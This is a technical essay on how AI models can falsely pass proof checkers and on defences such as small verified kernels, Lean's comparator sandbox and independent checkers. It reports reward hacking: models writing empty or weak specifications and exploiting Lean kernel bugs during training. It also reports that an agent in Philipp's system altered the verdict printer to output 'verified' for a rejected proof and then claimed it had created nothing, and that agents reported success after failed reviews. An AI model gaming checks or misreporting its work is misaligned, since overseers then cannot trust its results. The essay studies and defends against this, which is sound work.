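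Models can pass a checker even more easily when they write the specification themselves. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for writing Dafny specifications that were consistent with a given program. The model wrote specifications so weak that almost any program would satisfy them, and the researchers had to add another reward to counteract this.

*SpecRL* (2026) explains that this happens because a specification that requires nothing of the program passes verification, while a serious attempt with one mistake fails, so the empty one gets a higher reward. SpecRL's training gives no reward for empty specifications, changes to the program, or statements that tell the verifier to assume something without proof.

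A model may write a weak specification because complete ones are hard to write, not because it is gaming its reward. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for real software repairs. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit, and the faulty ones usually covered only part of the required behaviour. This was an evaluation, not a training run. A host that relies on such specifications has the same problem whatever the cause.

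A model can take similar shortcuts in Lean. If a file contains an axiom that states the desired theorem, the model can cite the axiom as its proof. Automatic tools used by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 problems with axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark of 325 problems. An early version of a problem about repeating words had contradictory assumptions, which also make a theorem trivial to prove.

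These shortcuts can look like achievements. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, appeared to solve an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its proof was valid, but the formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In the thread about DeepSeek, Rute recalled that his work on the prover Graph2Tac had run into a false axiom that the researchers had not thought to check for.

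No published study appears to show a model learning during training to exploit a soundness hole in Dafny, the Rust verifier Verus or Rust's type checker.

### Which route a model would reach first

A model in training will usually find an easier shortcut, such as a weak specification, before it finds a soundness hole. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 passes falsely because the specification is weak, and one in a million because of a soundness hole. Of every 1,001 false passes, 1,000 would come from the weak specification, so training would almost exclusively reinforce exploiting it. Repairing the specification would make false passes about a thousand times rarer, but all the remaining ones would come from the soundness hole.

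Soundness holes also differ greatly in how easily a model can trigger them by accident. DeepSeek's model needed only two ordinary events, a call to `apply?` and an error about levels, which could easily occur together by chance. In one false proof that Vamshi and Yang print, the model tries several standard tactics on a difficult step and puts `apply?` near the end of the list.

The holes found in Lean's kernel in 2026 are much harder to trigger. A model that wrote only ordinary Lean source could not have triggered the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Other exploits needed several precisely matched parts. An attempt missing even one part gets no reward, so reinforcement learning can't build such an exploit piece by piece.

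This protection is weaker for models that can plan. An agent's attempts are not random if it can read the checker's source code, run experiments and remember published bugs. For a published hole, *p* might be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. On a task with a 1% chance of honest success, the false share would then rise from 0.01% to about 9%.

Better models will also succeed honestly more often, which lowers the false share. If *p* and *q* both double, the false share stays the same. But people tend to give better models harder tasks, which keeps *q* low however much the models improve.

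### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026 two formal-methods specialists made a public bet of $256 on whether a false AI-generated Lean proof would mislead experts within a year. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice. To win, the side that expects such a proof needs all of the following:

- Somebody publishes the proof, and it passes comparator, Lean's recommended check.
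- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- At least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers that it is flawed.

The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

Both specialists expect that people will find more soundness bugs and that some AI systems will cheat. They disagree about whether a false proof could go undetected for two days while experts examined it.

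The person who thinks an AI system could pass a checker falsely without being asked to has worked on formal methods and security for about eight years. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He wonders whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by deliberate search or noticed some when a model exploited them in training. Lean's release notes suggest deliberate search but don't rule out the other explanation. He adds that people are bad at spotting traps in code, and that security researchers have repeatedly broken systems through parts that everyone had assumed were safe, including the physical behaviour of memory chips.

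His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, thinks exploits are fragile because one that gets past the kernel may still fail when somebody examines the proof another way. For example, Lean rejects the malformed definition from the false Collatz disproof if it is written out as ordinary source text. Suspicious metaprograms also tend to use a few recognisable commands, which reviewers can search for. Experts can also export a finished proof as plain data and examine it without running any of its author's code. He is less confident about proofs that run to millions of lines, and he admits he has given less thought to misleading statements.

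The false Collatz disproof nearly met the bet's terms before the bet was made. It passed comparator, and three days passed before anyone reported the underlying bug to Lean's developers. But even the specialist who expects a false proof to succeed says any reviewer could tell that this one was a cheat.

His opponent's case seems stronger for short proofs, where reviewers can read everything. It is weaker for very long ones. A subtly wrong statement may be the easiest way to satisfy the terms, because inspecting the proof would not reveal it.

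The bet runs until September 2027, and there has been no public report of a proof that meets the terms. Its outcome will be only weak evidence about unprompted cheating. A person could meet the terms by deliberately asking a model for a deceptive proof, while a false proof that emerged from training would not count if experts caught it within a day, if it never left the laboratory, or if nobody discovered the flaw.

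## Making the checker smaller and proving it correct

Both parties to the bet expect people to find more soundness bugs in Lean. A host can prepare by reducing the code in which such a bug could do harm and by relying on code that has been proved correct. Neither measure requires knowing who wrote a proof or why, so both apply to proofs from language models as much as to proofs from strangers.

### Small proof kernels

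A proof assistant contains a lot of code that searches for proofs, and its users write more. Under a design rule called the de Bruijn criterion, all of this code must eventually produce a complete proof in a simple language, and a small proof kernel then checks that proof. Bugs in the search code, such as tactics, therefore can't make the kernel accept a false proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, uses Adam Chlipala's definition of the criterion, which requires the simple language to be about as complex as the formal foundations that mathematicians propose, such as set theory.

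Line counts from this and earlier sections give a rough idea of what the design saves:

| Code that must be correct | Lines |
|---|---|
| Whole trusted base of Appel's group | under 2,700 |
| nanoda, checking logic only | under 5,000 |
| eBPF verifier in Linux 6.11 | over 22,000 |
| Condition generator in a commercial proof-carrying system | 23,000 |

A 5,000-line checker can still have soundness bugs, even though a careful reader can get through it in a few days. At the rate found in early Java browsers, one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines, nanoda would have one or two. In March, Stérin's model produced two proofs of False in nanoda, and Jeremy Chen reported another soundness bug there in July. The close agreement is partly luck, since browsers and proof checkers have little in common.

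One reason is that many soundness holes are missing checks, and leaving out a check makes a program shorter. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture relied on a missing check. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, observes in *Lean4Lean* that soundness bugs usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. Such a developer writes neither the check nor a test for it. A missing check is easier to spot in a short program, but only for a reader who knows it should be there.

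Kernels also grow as developers add features. Lean 4's developers kept its kernel in C++ when they rewrote most of the rest of the system, and they added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types, and a direct way to take a field out of a structure. All three additions caused problems in 2026. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested types, one of Selsam's reports concerned fields taken out of proofs, and an old version of the arithmetic library could produce unsound results. Carneiro had already called Lean 4's first soundness bugs a cautionary tale about trying to do better than an earlier system "through sheer force of will".

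### Translation into a simpler theory

Lean 3 had a simpler kernel partly because it translated complicated types into simpler ones first. It turned a nested definition, such as a tree containing a list of smaller trees, into ordinary inductive types, and the kernel checked only those. A mistake in the translation might have given the user a useless type, but it could not have produced a proof of False, because the kernel would still have checked the result by its ordinary rules.

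The simplification can go much further, because a few basic types are enough to construct the rest. The most important is the W-type, a general type of trees in which each node's label determines its branches. For example, the natural numbers are trees whose nodes are labeled either "zero", with no branches, or "successor", with one. The number 2 is a chain of two successor nodes ending in a zero node.

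The project lean-inductive-models applies this approach to Lean 4. With a complete translation, a host could check proofs using a kernel that has no code for nested types, which would remove a possible source of soundness bugs. The host would also have to confirm that the translated theorem still means the same as the original, because otherwise the kernel could accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

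According to *Lean4Lean*, Lean's developers abandoned their translation because it was slow and did not handle every definition. A participant in a 2024 discussion on Lean's forum believed speed was the main reason. In an earlier discussion, Chris B. (2022) questioned whether simplifying the kernel would help much. He argued that anyone who trusts the general rules enough to accept a few basic inductive types has "already bought and paid for the underlying theory". That is fair about the theory, but a simpler kernel would not contain the code for nested types, where the Collatz bug was.

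### Foundational proof-carrying code

Appel's foundational proof-carrying code removes the type system itself from the trusted base. The host describes in logic what each machine instruction does and which memory accesses its policy permits. Write *s* → *s*′ if the processor can go from state *s* to state *s*′ by one permitted instruction. A forbidden access has no next state, so a program that attempts one gets stuck. Safety then means that the program never gets stuck:

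safe(*s*) = for every *s*′ that the program can reach from *s*, there is some *s*″ with *s*′ → *s*″

The producer may still use types to organise the proof, but must define each type as a statement about the machine, such as "register 1 holds the address of a readable word", and prove every typing rule from the definitions of the instructions. The host's proof checker checks those proofs too.

This would have caught the hole in Java's generics. Java's checker infers that T is a subtype of U from the existence of a value of type `Constrain<U, ? super T>`. Proving that rule from a description of what the machine does would require considering every value of the type. The proof would fail at null, and without a proof nobody could use the rule. Researchers on the RustBelt project defined the meaning of Rust's types in a similar way, but for a small model language instead of machine code.

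The drawback is that somebody has to prove things that are assumed in other systems. The host also still depends on its description of the processor. If that description gives only the result of each instruction, it omits the speculative execution that Spectre exploits, and a proof based on it would not rule out such an attack.

### Candle and MetaRocq

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives a logical reason why testing can't establish that a program is safe. One example is enough to show that a program has an exploit, but the claim that it has none covers infinitely many possible inputs, so it takes a proof to establish, not a finite number of passed tests. The same is true of proof checkers, because an accepted proof of False is in effect an exploit.

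A complete soundness proof for a checker has two parts:

1. If the checker accepts *p* as a proof of φ, then φ follows from the rules of the logic.
2. If φ follows from the rules of the logic, then φ is true.

The first part is about the program and the second is about the rules. Candle, a verified version of the small proof assistant HOL Light, has proofs of both. Its developers wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. The first part therefore covers the machine code that runs, not just the source code, so Candle's users don't have to trust a compiler.

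Candle's developers did the proof in another proof assistant, HOL4. The proof assumes that HOL4 is sound and that the formal description of the processor matches the real one. The second part also assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists, which HOL4 can't prove. One of Candle's four developers, Ramana Kumar, is presumably the person who later published the false Collatz disproof.

Candle's guarantee is the most complete in this section, but it applies to a simpler logic than Lean's or Rocq's, and a host can't use Candle to check Lean proofs.

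The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) has formalised much of Rocq's type theory inside Rocq and produced a type checker with proofs of soundness and completeness. According to *Lean4Lean*, the soundness proof assumes that simplifying a well-typed expression always terminates. MetaRocq also takes as an axiom the guard checker, which tests whether recursive definitions terminate, so the proof does not cover a component that has caused soundness bugs before.

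In 2024 MetaRocq's checker also couldn't process Rocq's standard library, because it lacked eta-conversion (the rule that a function *f* equals the function that takes *x* and returns *f*(*x*)) and template polymorphism (which lets one definition work at several type levels). Most Rocq users rely on the ordinary kernel anyway, a separate program that MetaRocq's proof doesn't cover.

### lean4lean

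MetaRocq's developers proved theorems about a checker that was missing some features. Carneiro instead wrote a complete checker, lean4lean, and then started proving it correct. In his test, lean4lean checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

Lean4lean is a close translation of the official kernel from C++ into Lean. *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, warns that lean4lean probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". But because the two are so similar, an error that prevents a proof about lean4lean often exists in the official kernel too. The 2026 version of *Lean4Lean* reports that work on the proofs had already exposed one soundness bug, since fixed.

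That version contains correctness proofs for parts of the checker. Carneiro eventually wants to prove that whenever lean4lean assigns a type to an expression, the expression has that type under Lean's rules. Two large parts of the theory behind this proof are missing.

The first is unique typing, the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro published a proof in 2019 but later found an error in it. In Lean, whether an expression has a type can depend on whether two expressions are equal, and vice versa. To avoid circular reasoning, the proof assigned numbered levels to the typing arguments. If a variable in an argument at level *i* was replaced with an expression typed at level *j*, the result had to be at level max(*i*, *j*). The induction failed because Carneiro could guarantee only level *i* + *j*, which for levels 2 and 3 is 5 instead of the required 3. He still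 believes the claim is true, and lean4lean's correctness proof depends on some form of it.

The second missing part is inductive types. Lean4lean's program handles them completely, including nested ones. Its formal theory has a general rule for adding the equations that come with a new type, but Carneiro has not yet specified which equations a valid definition may add. Without restrictions, someone could add 0 = 1. He calls the missing specification "a known gap" and the largest remaining piece of theoretical work.

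Two of the worst bugs in Lean's official kernel in 2026, the Collatz bug and the equality fault, involved inductive types. Proving that the kernel's equality test accepts only equal expressions would not have exposed the equality fault, because the test never accepted unequal ones. Finding the fault by proof would have required a theory of how the kernel generates recursors, which is one of the things lean4lean lacks.

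Another obstacle is that checking a Lean proof may never end. Lean4lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls to certain functions. This can make it reject a valid proof but not accept an invalid one, and the limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

The argument that Lean's rules are sound exists only on paper. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), POPL's announcement of a January conference talk, says that nobody has formalised it. In March, Stérin's model found a proof of False in lean4lean, so a host should not treat the partial proofs as a guarantee.

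### Checkers built by AI agents

Verifying a checker for Lean or Rocq takes experts years, partly because the rules of these systems are so complicated. Certificates from automatic solvers are much simpler. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for a set of verified checkers for such certificates. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, is reporting on his own system.

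Many verification tools trust a solver. Verus, for example, translates a Rust program and its specification into logical formulas and accepts the program if the solver z3 finds each formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true. Anyone can check a solution z3 finds by substituting it into the formula, but if z3 wrongly reports that no solution exists, Verus accepts a false proof.

A certificate gives the host something to check. Consider these four clauses, in which *x* and *y* can each be true or false:

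1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No choice of *x* and *y* satisfies all four. A certificate in LRAT, a standard format, can show this in two steps, each with hints about which clauses to use:

- Step 5 adds the clause *x*, with hints 1 and 2. If *x* were false, clause 1 would require *y* to be true, and clause 2 would then fail.
- Step 6 adds a contradiction, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 makes *y* true, and clause 4 then fails.

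The checker just follows the hints and never has to search, so it can be small enough to verify.

#### The design

For each certificate format, Philipp's agents first wrote definitions in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that any checker following them is sound. Isabelle generated a slow reference checker from these definitions. The agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. The definition of a correct LRAT check takes only 26 lines of Isabelle.

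A person reviewed the definitions but not the code or proofs. The system then blocked the agents writing the checkers from changing the definitions. Philipp designed it for agents that might behave like "an adversary that is rewarded for a passing verdict".

Using Verus to verify the new checkers was circular, because Verus relies on z3, one of the solvers that the checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust. Philipp therefore modified z3 to produce certificates and used the checkers to examine every answer that Verus had needed, including those used to verify the checkers themselves. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages in about the time that Verus had taken to verify the packages.

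The perfect score is weak evidence that the format would cover other people's code. The three new checkers account for 3,533 of the queries, or 95%. The rest come from 17 small examples, nine from Philipp's own tutorial and eight that an agent wrote to survey Verus's features. Philipp acknowledges that the result shows that the format covers the code it was built for.

#### The defects

Comparing the verified checkers with existing tools exposed soundness bugs in three unverified proof checkers. The simplest was in the widely used drat-trim, which reads numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it can take 010 to mean 8 and confuse two different variables. A companion program to drat-trim accepted final proof steps whose hints didn't lead to a contradiction.

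Philipp also found that five solvers gave wrong answers, including z3 and clasp, which solves a kind of logic program. He reported most of the bugs on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both bugs in clasp, and z3's developers had closed all three z3 reports, two with a fix.

The fault in Sundance, a newer solver, was a specification gap. Sundance ignored commands to discard earlier assumptions, so it solved a different problem from the one in its input. It then produced a valid certificate for the problem it had solved, which the verified LRAT checker correctly accepted. A host has to read the input itself and confirm that the certificate is about the problem given there. Necula and Lee required the same when they had the host run its own condition generator.

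Philipp tested his system by planting defects in it. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary code and procedures around them had six gaps. For example, the system stopped agents from changing a definition in an editor but let them change it with a shell command. An agent told to attack the system altered the function that prints the verdict so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed all six gaps, but the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable them.

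The agents also judged their own work unreliably in other ways. Another part of the system checks that Verus translated its intermediate code into the right formulas. Its definitions failed four of six reviews, and the program reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, an agent found that two parts of the system could read the same text differently, which allowed a false proof to pass. The reviewer was separate from the agent that wrote the code, but nearly all the agents used the same model, so they may share blind spots.

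#### What the trust manifest still lists

Philipp's system comes with a manifest of everything a user still has to trust. It includes:

- the definitions and their copies in Verus
- Isabelle's proof kernel and code generator
- the compilers
- the part of Verus that turns Rust into formulas, and Verus's standard library
- the parsers that read problems, and the code that prints verdicts
- the tools that protect the definitions from the agents

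The code listed in the manifest totals about 15,000 lines, excluding Isabelle, Verus and the compilers. That is three times the size of nanoda's checking logic, but it covers several certificate formats and includes some code whose output the checkers examine anyway. The trusted base for a single format is much smaller.

The part of Verus that translates Rust is a serious concern on this list, because Philipp knows of three bugs in the version he used that let an ordinary program pass verification with a false claim about itself. Certifying z3's answers doesn't catch these bugs, because z3 correctly solves a formula that Verus has mistranslated. He argues that the bugs don't endanger his own checkers, because his checkers avoid the affected features and a checker that doesn't depend on Verus has also accepted every certificate.

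Philipp suggests using such checkers to reward models in training, since a model could not then earn a reward by exploiting a bug in a solver. A model could still exploit a weak specification, which earlier sections identified as the easier way to get a false pass.

### The regress objection

Each of these projects replaces trust in one program with trust in another. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) use this point in *The Industrialization of Noise* to argue against machine-checked mathematics in general.

 

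The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts and said that Lean had checked 162 of them. In response, DeMillo and Lipton ask "Who Checks the Checker?" They write that to accept such a proof, a mathematician has to trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can insert a hidden flaw into a program whose source code looks correct.

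The proposed list of what a host must trust is too long. A host doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the proof wherever it came from. The translation matters only for the statement of the theorem, where a mistake would be a specification gap. But the compiler and the kernel do belong on the list, and the soundness bugs of 2026 support including them.

They also say that nanoda accepted the false Collatz disproof because it shared blind spots with Lean's kernel, but the Lean Language Reference describes the bug in nanoda as unrelated.

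The usual reply to the regress is that each step can reduce what has to be trusted, even though the chain still ends in something unproved. A Candle user doesn't have to trust Candle's source code or its compiler, but does have to trust HOL4 and a description of the processor. A flaw like Thompson's would affect that user only if it made HOL4 accept a false theorem about Candle's machine code. This is possible, but much harder than hiding a flaw in an ordinary compiler.

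DeMillo and Lipton also warn that a single false lemma in a shared library could make every later result worthless. That is true while the lemma goes unnoticed. Once somebody finds the bug, people can recheck everything with the corrected checker, which takes less than an hour for Mathlib. Proofs that relied on the bug will fail, and the rest will still pass. Mathematicians can't recheck ordinary published proofs nearly as quickly.

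### The limit from Gödel's theorem

Mathematical logic sets a limit that no amount of engineering can remove. For a formal system *T*, the statement that *T* is consistent is:

Con(*T*) = there is no proof of False in *T*

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has rules that a program can check, then it can't prove its own consistency. Lean and Rocq both meet the last two conditions. A complete proof in Lean that Lean's rules never lead to a false statement would also prove that Lean is consistent, so if Lean is consistent, no such proof exists.

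Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

Gödel's theorem blocks only the second part of a soundness proof, the part about the rules. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving in Lean that a checker follows Lean's rules, which is what lean4lean is meant to establish. Every soundness hole in the earlier sections came from a mistaken rule, faulty code or something in the checker's surroundings. None came from an inconsistency in a standard foundation of mathematics, so the theorem doesn't excuse them.

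For the second part, logicians use a stronger system. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's rules are consistent if standard set theory stays consistent when we assume that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Set theory can't prove that they exist, but mathematicians have studied them for a long time without finding a contradiction. The proof predates Lean 4, and *Lean4Lean* says it doesn't directly apply to the newer rules for nested types and structures.

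Kang and Kim include this limit in their definition of assurance, under which a statement is assured only relative to a formal system that people fix in advance and assume is consistent. They add that proving a program safe moves the remaining risk elsewhere instead of eliminating it. For the checkers in this section, some of that risk is in the logic and the hardware, but more is probably in the definitions that people still have to read. For example, Philipp's LRAT theorem guarantees only that the checker accepts no false certificate. A checker that rejected everything, or secretly copied its input to an attacker, would still satisfy the theorem.

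## Independent checkers, isolation and run-time protection

Smaller and verified checkers should have fewer soundness holes, but most hosts today depend on checkers that may still have them. A host can plan for this by requiring a second checker to agree with the first. It can also limit what accepted code can do, in case the check was wrong.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, the source of several test proofs in earlier sections, uses the same files to test every checker that developers submit. Each file is an exported proof, a plain-text list of definitions and proofs that a checker can read without running any of the author's code. The collection has 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases that a checker may accept or reject.

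The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and finally by speed on Mathlib. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and this doesn't count as a mistake.

In February 2026 the arena had five checkers. By late November it had 36 entries, in languages as different as Rust, COBOL and TeX, and 27 of them accepted none of the invalid proofs. This is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because the tests are public and many record known faults, so a developer can keep correcting a checker until it passes them all. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the arena also can't distinguish nanoda rejecting a proof from nanoda failing for some other reason, so it counts both as rejections.

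Lean has no complete written specification to settle disagreements between checkers. In the discussion that accompanied the launch of *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) wrote that he had little to go on except the behaviour of the official kernel. For example, nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. This could not be used to derive False, but Breitner counted it as an error because the official kernel rejects such theorems. Nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, then added the check.

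Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* records a more serious fault in nanoda. An exported proof includes the computation rules for each inductive type. A checker should derive these rules independently and compare them with the imported ones, but nanoda compared the imported rules with themselves. It therefore accepted any rules, including some that led to a proof of False. Valid proofs still passed, so ordinary use did not reveal the fault. Bailey has since fixed it.

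A second check takes little time. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16.0 minutes, and the arena's fastest entry, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions executed, so they don't include any speedup from using several processor cores.

### How comparator works

Before one of these checkers can check an untrusted Lean file, someone must turn the file into an exported proof, which means running the author's metaprograms. Lean's developers wrote comparator to do this safely for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs also uses it.

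Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

1. The host writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It also lists the axioms that a proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones.
2. The untrusted generator supplies a solution file, which should contain the same theorem with a real proof.
3. Comparator builds the challenge and exports it as text.
4. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox. The author's metaprograms can read files there, but they can't use the network and can write to only a few places.
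5. Comparator exports the solution as text, in another sandbox.
6. Comparator compares the two exports. Every definition that the theorem's statement depends on must be the same in both.
7. Comparator goes through everything the proof uses and rejects any axiom that is not on the host's list.
8. The official proof kernel checks the exported solution from the beginning. If the host has turned on the option, nanoda checks it too.

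The comparison in step 6 guards against a proof of the wrong statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives the example of a file that redefines + as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's ordinary tools accepted the file, and even the printed theorem looked as expected. Rute proposed an official tool to compare untrusted proofs with trusted statements, partly because of DeepSeek's false proofs. The tool people recommended at the time would not have caught these proofs, because it didn't check that the file contained the theorem.

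Step 7 would have stopped Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed an extra axiom to accept the result of compiled code.

The text export matters because Lean's compiled files are dangerous to load. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presents another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that two older tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted. The proof put a malformed number into memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory results for it. The older tools loaded compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator's export printed it as an ordinary number, and the proof failed.

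Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained in the same discussion that the checker loads a compiled file straight into its memory and then follows whatever addresses it finds there. He expects a skilled attacker could construct many exploits of this kind. He thinks a proof kernel can't guard against them all, so the only consistent defence is never to load such files. The text format also stopped Hulin's bug from July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference, that bug required a malicious metaprogram to run in the same process as the kernel, and comparator keeps the two apart.

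Comparator has its own trusted base. Its sandbox, landrun, depends on the Linux kernel, and the instructions add a setting to block a known weakness in landrun until Linux 7.1 fixes it. The host must never have compiled the solution outside the sandbox, because compiling it there could have let it alter the challenge. Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, apparently an older copy of the documentation, warns that nobody had independently tested the program's resistance to malicious input.

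The final kernel check runs inside comparator's process. According to the documentation, this is safe because the worst an exploit could do there is make the kernel accept a false proof, which it could also do from a separate process. That reasoning works if the host relies on the official kernel alone. It is less convincing if nanoda must also accept the proof, because an exploit that corrupted comparator's memory might also affect how comparator handles nanoda's result. Böving wanted to move the kernel check into a separate process but found that Lean's reference counting made this difficult.

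Comparator can't close every specification gap, because some challenges leave a definition for the generator to fill in. For example, a host might ask for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping to get True or False. The generator could answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof of equivalence would then be valid but trivial. According to the documentation, a person or another program must always review such answers.

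Bailey objected to Rute's proposal because he thought that rechecking everything a proof depends on was suitable for important results but too slow for training an AI system. If each of the 8,192 proofs in one of DeepSeek's training steps used all of Mathlib, rechecking the library for every proof would take nanoda about 2,200 processor-hours per step and nano-lean about 143, at the arena's current speeds. A trainer could avoid most of this work by checking the library once and then checking only what each proof adds. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to reward proofs without a full check than it was in 2025.

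### Whether both checkers need the same bug

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued that an attacker would need to find the same bug in every proof kernel. Lean's slides from June make a weaker claim, that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Later cases support only the weaker claim.

| Fault | Official kernel before the fix | nanoda | lean4lean |
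|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (July) | accepted | rejected | current version rejects |
| Collatz file, which used that fault | accepted | older version accepted, through an unrelated bug | no result published |
| Unreliable equality test (August) | accepted both exploits | rejected both | current version rejects |
| Faulty test for propositions (August) | accepted | accepted | believed unaffected |
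| Overflowing reference count (August) | could accept a proof of False | unaffected | possibly exposed, because it uses the same runtime |

The results for August come mainly from Lean (2026), the release notes for version 4.33.1. The faulty test for propositions fits de Moura's description, since the official kernel and nanoda made the same mistake. But a second checker caught the exploit that used the equality fault. Lean-inductive-models also caught both exploits.

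The Collatz file is a counterexample to de Moura's claim, because it exploited a different bug in each checker. An attacker therefore needs a usable hole in each checker, and the holes can be unrelated. If *A*₁ is the set of false proofs that the first checker accepts and *A*₂ is the set that the second accepts, the attacker needs a proof that belongs to both:

*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ≠ ∅

A shared bug is the simplest way to get such a proof, but any overlap will do.

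An attacker can't always combine unrelated bugs in two checkers to get a false proof past both. If one false proof passes only the first checker and another passes only the second, a file containing both will fail because each checker will reject the proof meant for the other. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with others because the official kernel left a whole expression unexamined, and an attacker could fill that space with anything nanoda would accept. According to the Lean Language Reference, the nature of the bug made it possible to exploit unrelated bugs in another checker at the same time.

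### The chance that both checkers fail

Suppose that an attacker with a certain budget has a 10% chance of finding a usable hole in each of two checkers. For simplicity, suppose also that the attacker can always combine the two holes. The chance of getting a false proof past both is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first fails)

If two checkers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the second checker instead fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, the chance is 10% × 30%, or 3%. The second checker still removes 70% of the risk, but the remaining risk is three times what a host would calculate by assuming independence.

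Assuming that checkers fail independently underestimates how often they all fail together, by a larger factor with each extra checker. If three checkers each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If instead the second fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, and the third fails in 30% of the cases where the first two do, all three fail together 0.9% of the time, nine times as often.

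Nobody has measured the conditional chance for Lean's checkers. Lean's release notes include nanoda's results for four of the faults in the table, the phantom parameters and the three from August. Nanoda shared one of the four, or 25%, which is close to the figure in the example, but four bugs are far too few for an estimate. People also found most of them by attacking the official kernel, so a search that started with nanoda might find a different set.

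The arena's results are another sign that failures cluster. Nine of the 36 entries wrongly accept at least one invalid proof, for 29 wrong acceptances in total. That is an average of about 0.3 for each of the 97 invalid proofs, but one test accounts for six. Judging by their names, those six entries come from four projects, two of which submitted two versions each. Even counting each project once, four is far above the average. The test's name suggests that it concerns the computation rules for nested inductive types, where Lean's official kernel has also had trouble.

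The probabilities also depend on the host keeping its checkers up to date. The Collatz file, for instance, got past only an outdated copy of nanoda. An attacker doesn't need luck to find a soundness bug that is already public, so a host that updates the official kernel but not nanoda might as well treat nanoda's chance of failure as close to 100%. If the official kernel's chance is 10%, the chance that both fail is also about 10%, and the second checker adds almost no protection.

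If the host requires both checkers to agree, it loses every valid proof that either one fails to accept. Nanoda declines 2 of the arena's 150 valid tests, and lean4lean wrongly rejects 7. A host that needs only a warning could accept every proof the official kernel accepts and have a person review any disagreement.

### Shared code and shared assumptions

The number of checkers is a poor measure of how much protection they give. Several entries in the Lean Kernel Arena are variants of others. For example, the arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda with a shortcut that skips some type comparisons. A fork starts with all the bugs of the original, and a shortcut may add more.

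Lean4lean is a close translation of the official kernel but apparently did not have the faulty test for propositions, while nanoda, the more independent of the two, did. Separate authors can therefore make the same mistake, even one that a close translation happens to correct.

Checkers with different code can still share a runtime or library. Lean4lean runs on Lean's runtime, so a fault in the runtime's memory management could affect both it and the official kernel. *Lean4Lean* acknowledged in 2024 that there were reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker. Similarly, only a checker that doesn't use the GMP arithmetic library would catch bugs in it.

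All the checkers in the arena also read files produced by the same export program. If that program exported a different theorem from the one in the source, every checker could correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. A participant in the arena discussion argued that the code that reads these files belongs to the trusted base because it could change what a theorem means.

The lack of a specification makes independence even harder. A developer who is unsure how a rule should work will probably look at what the official kernel does, and may copy a mistake along with the rule. Checkers written by the same language model might also share mistakes, even if they are in different programming languages. Philipp's system has this weakness too.

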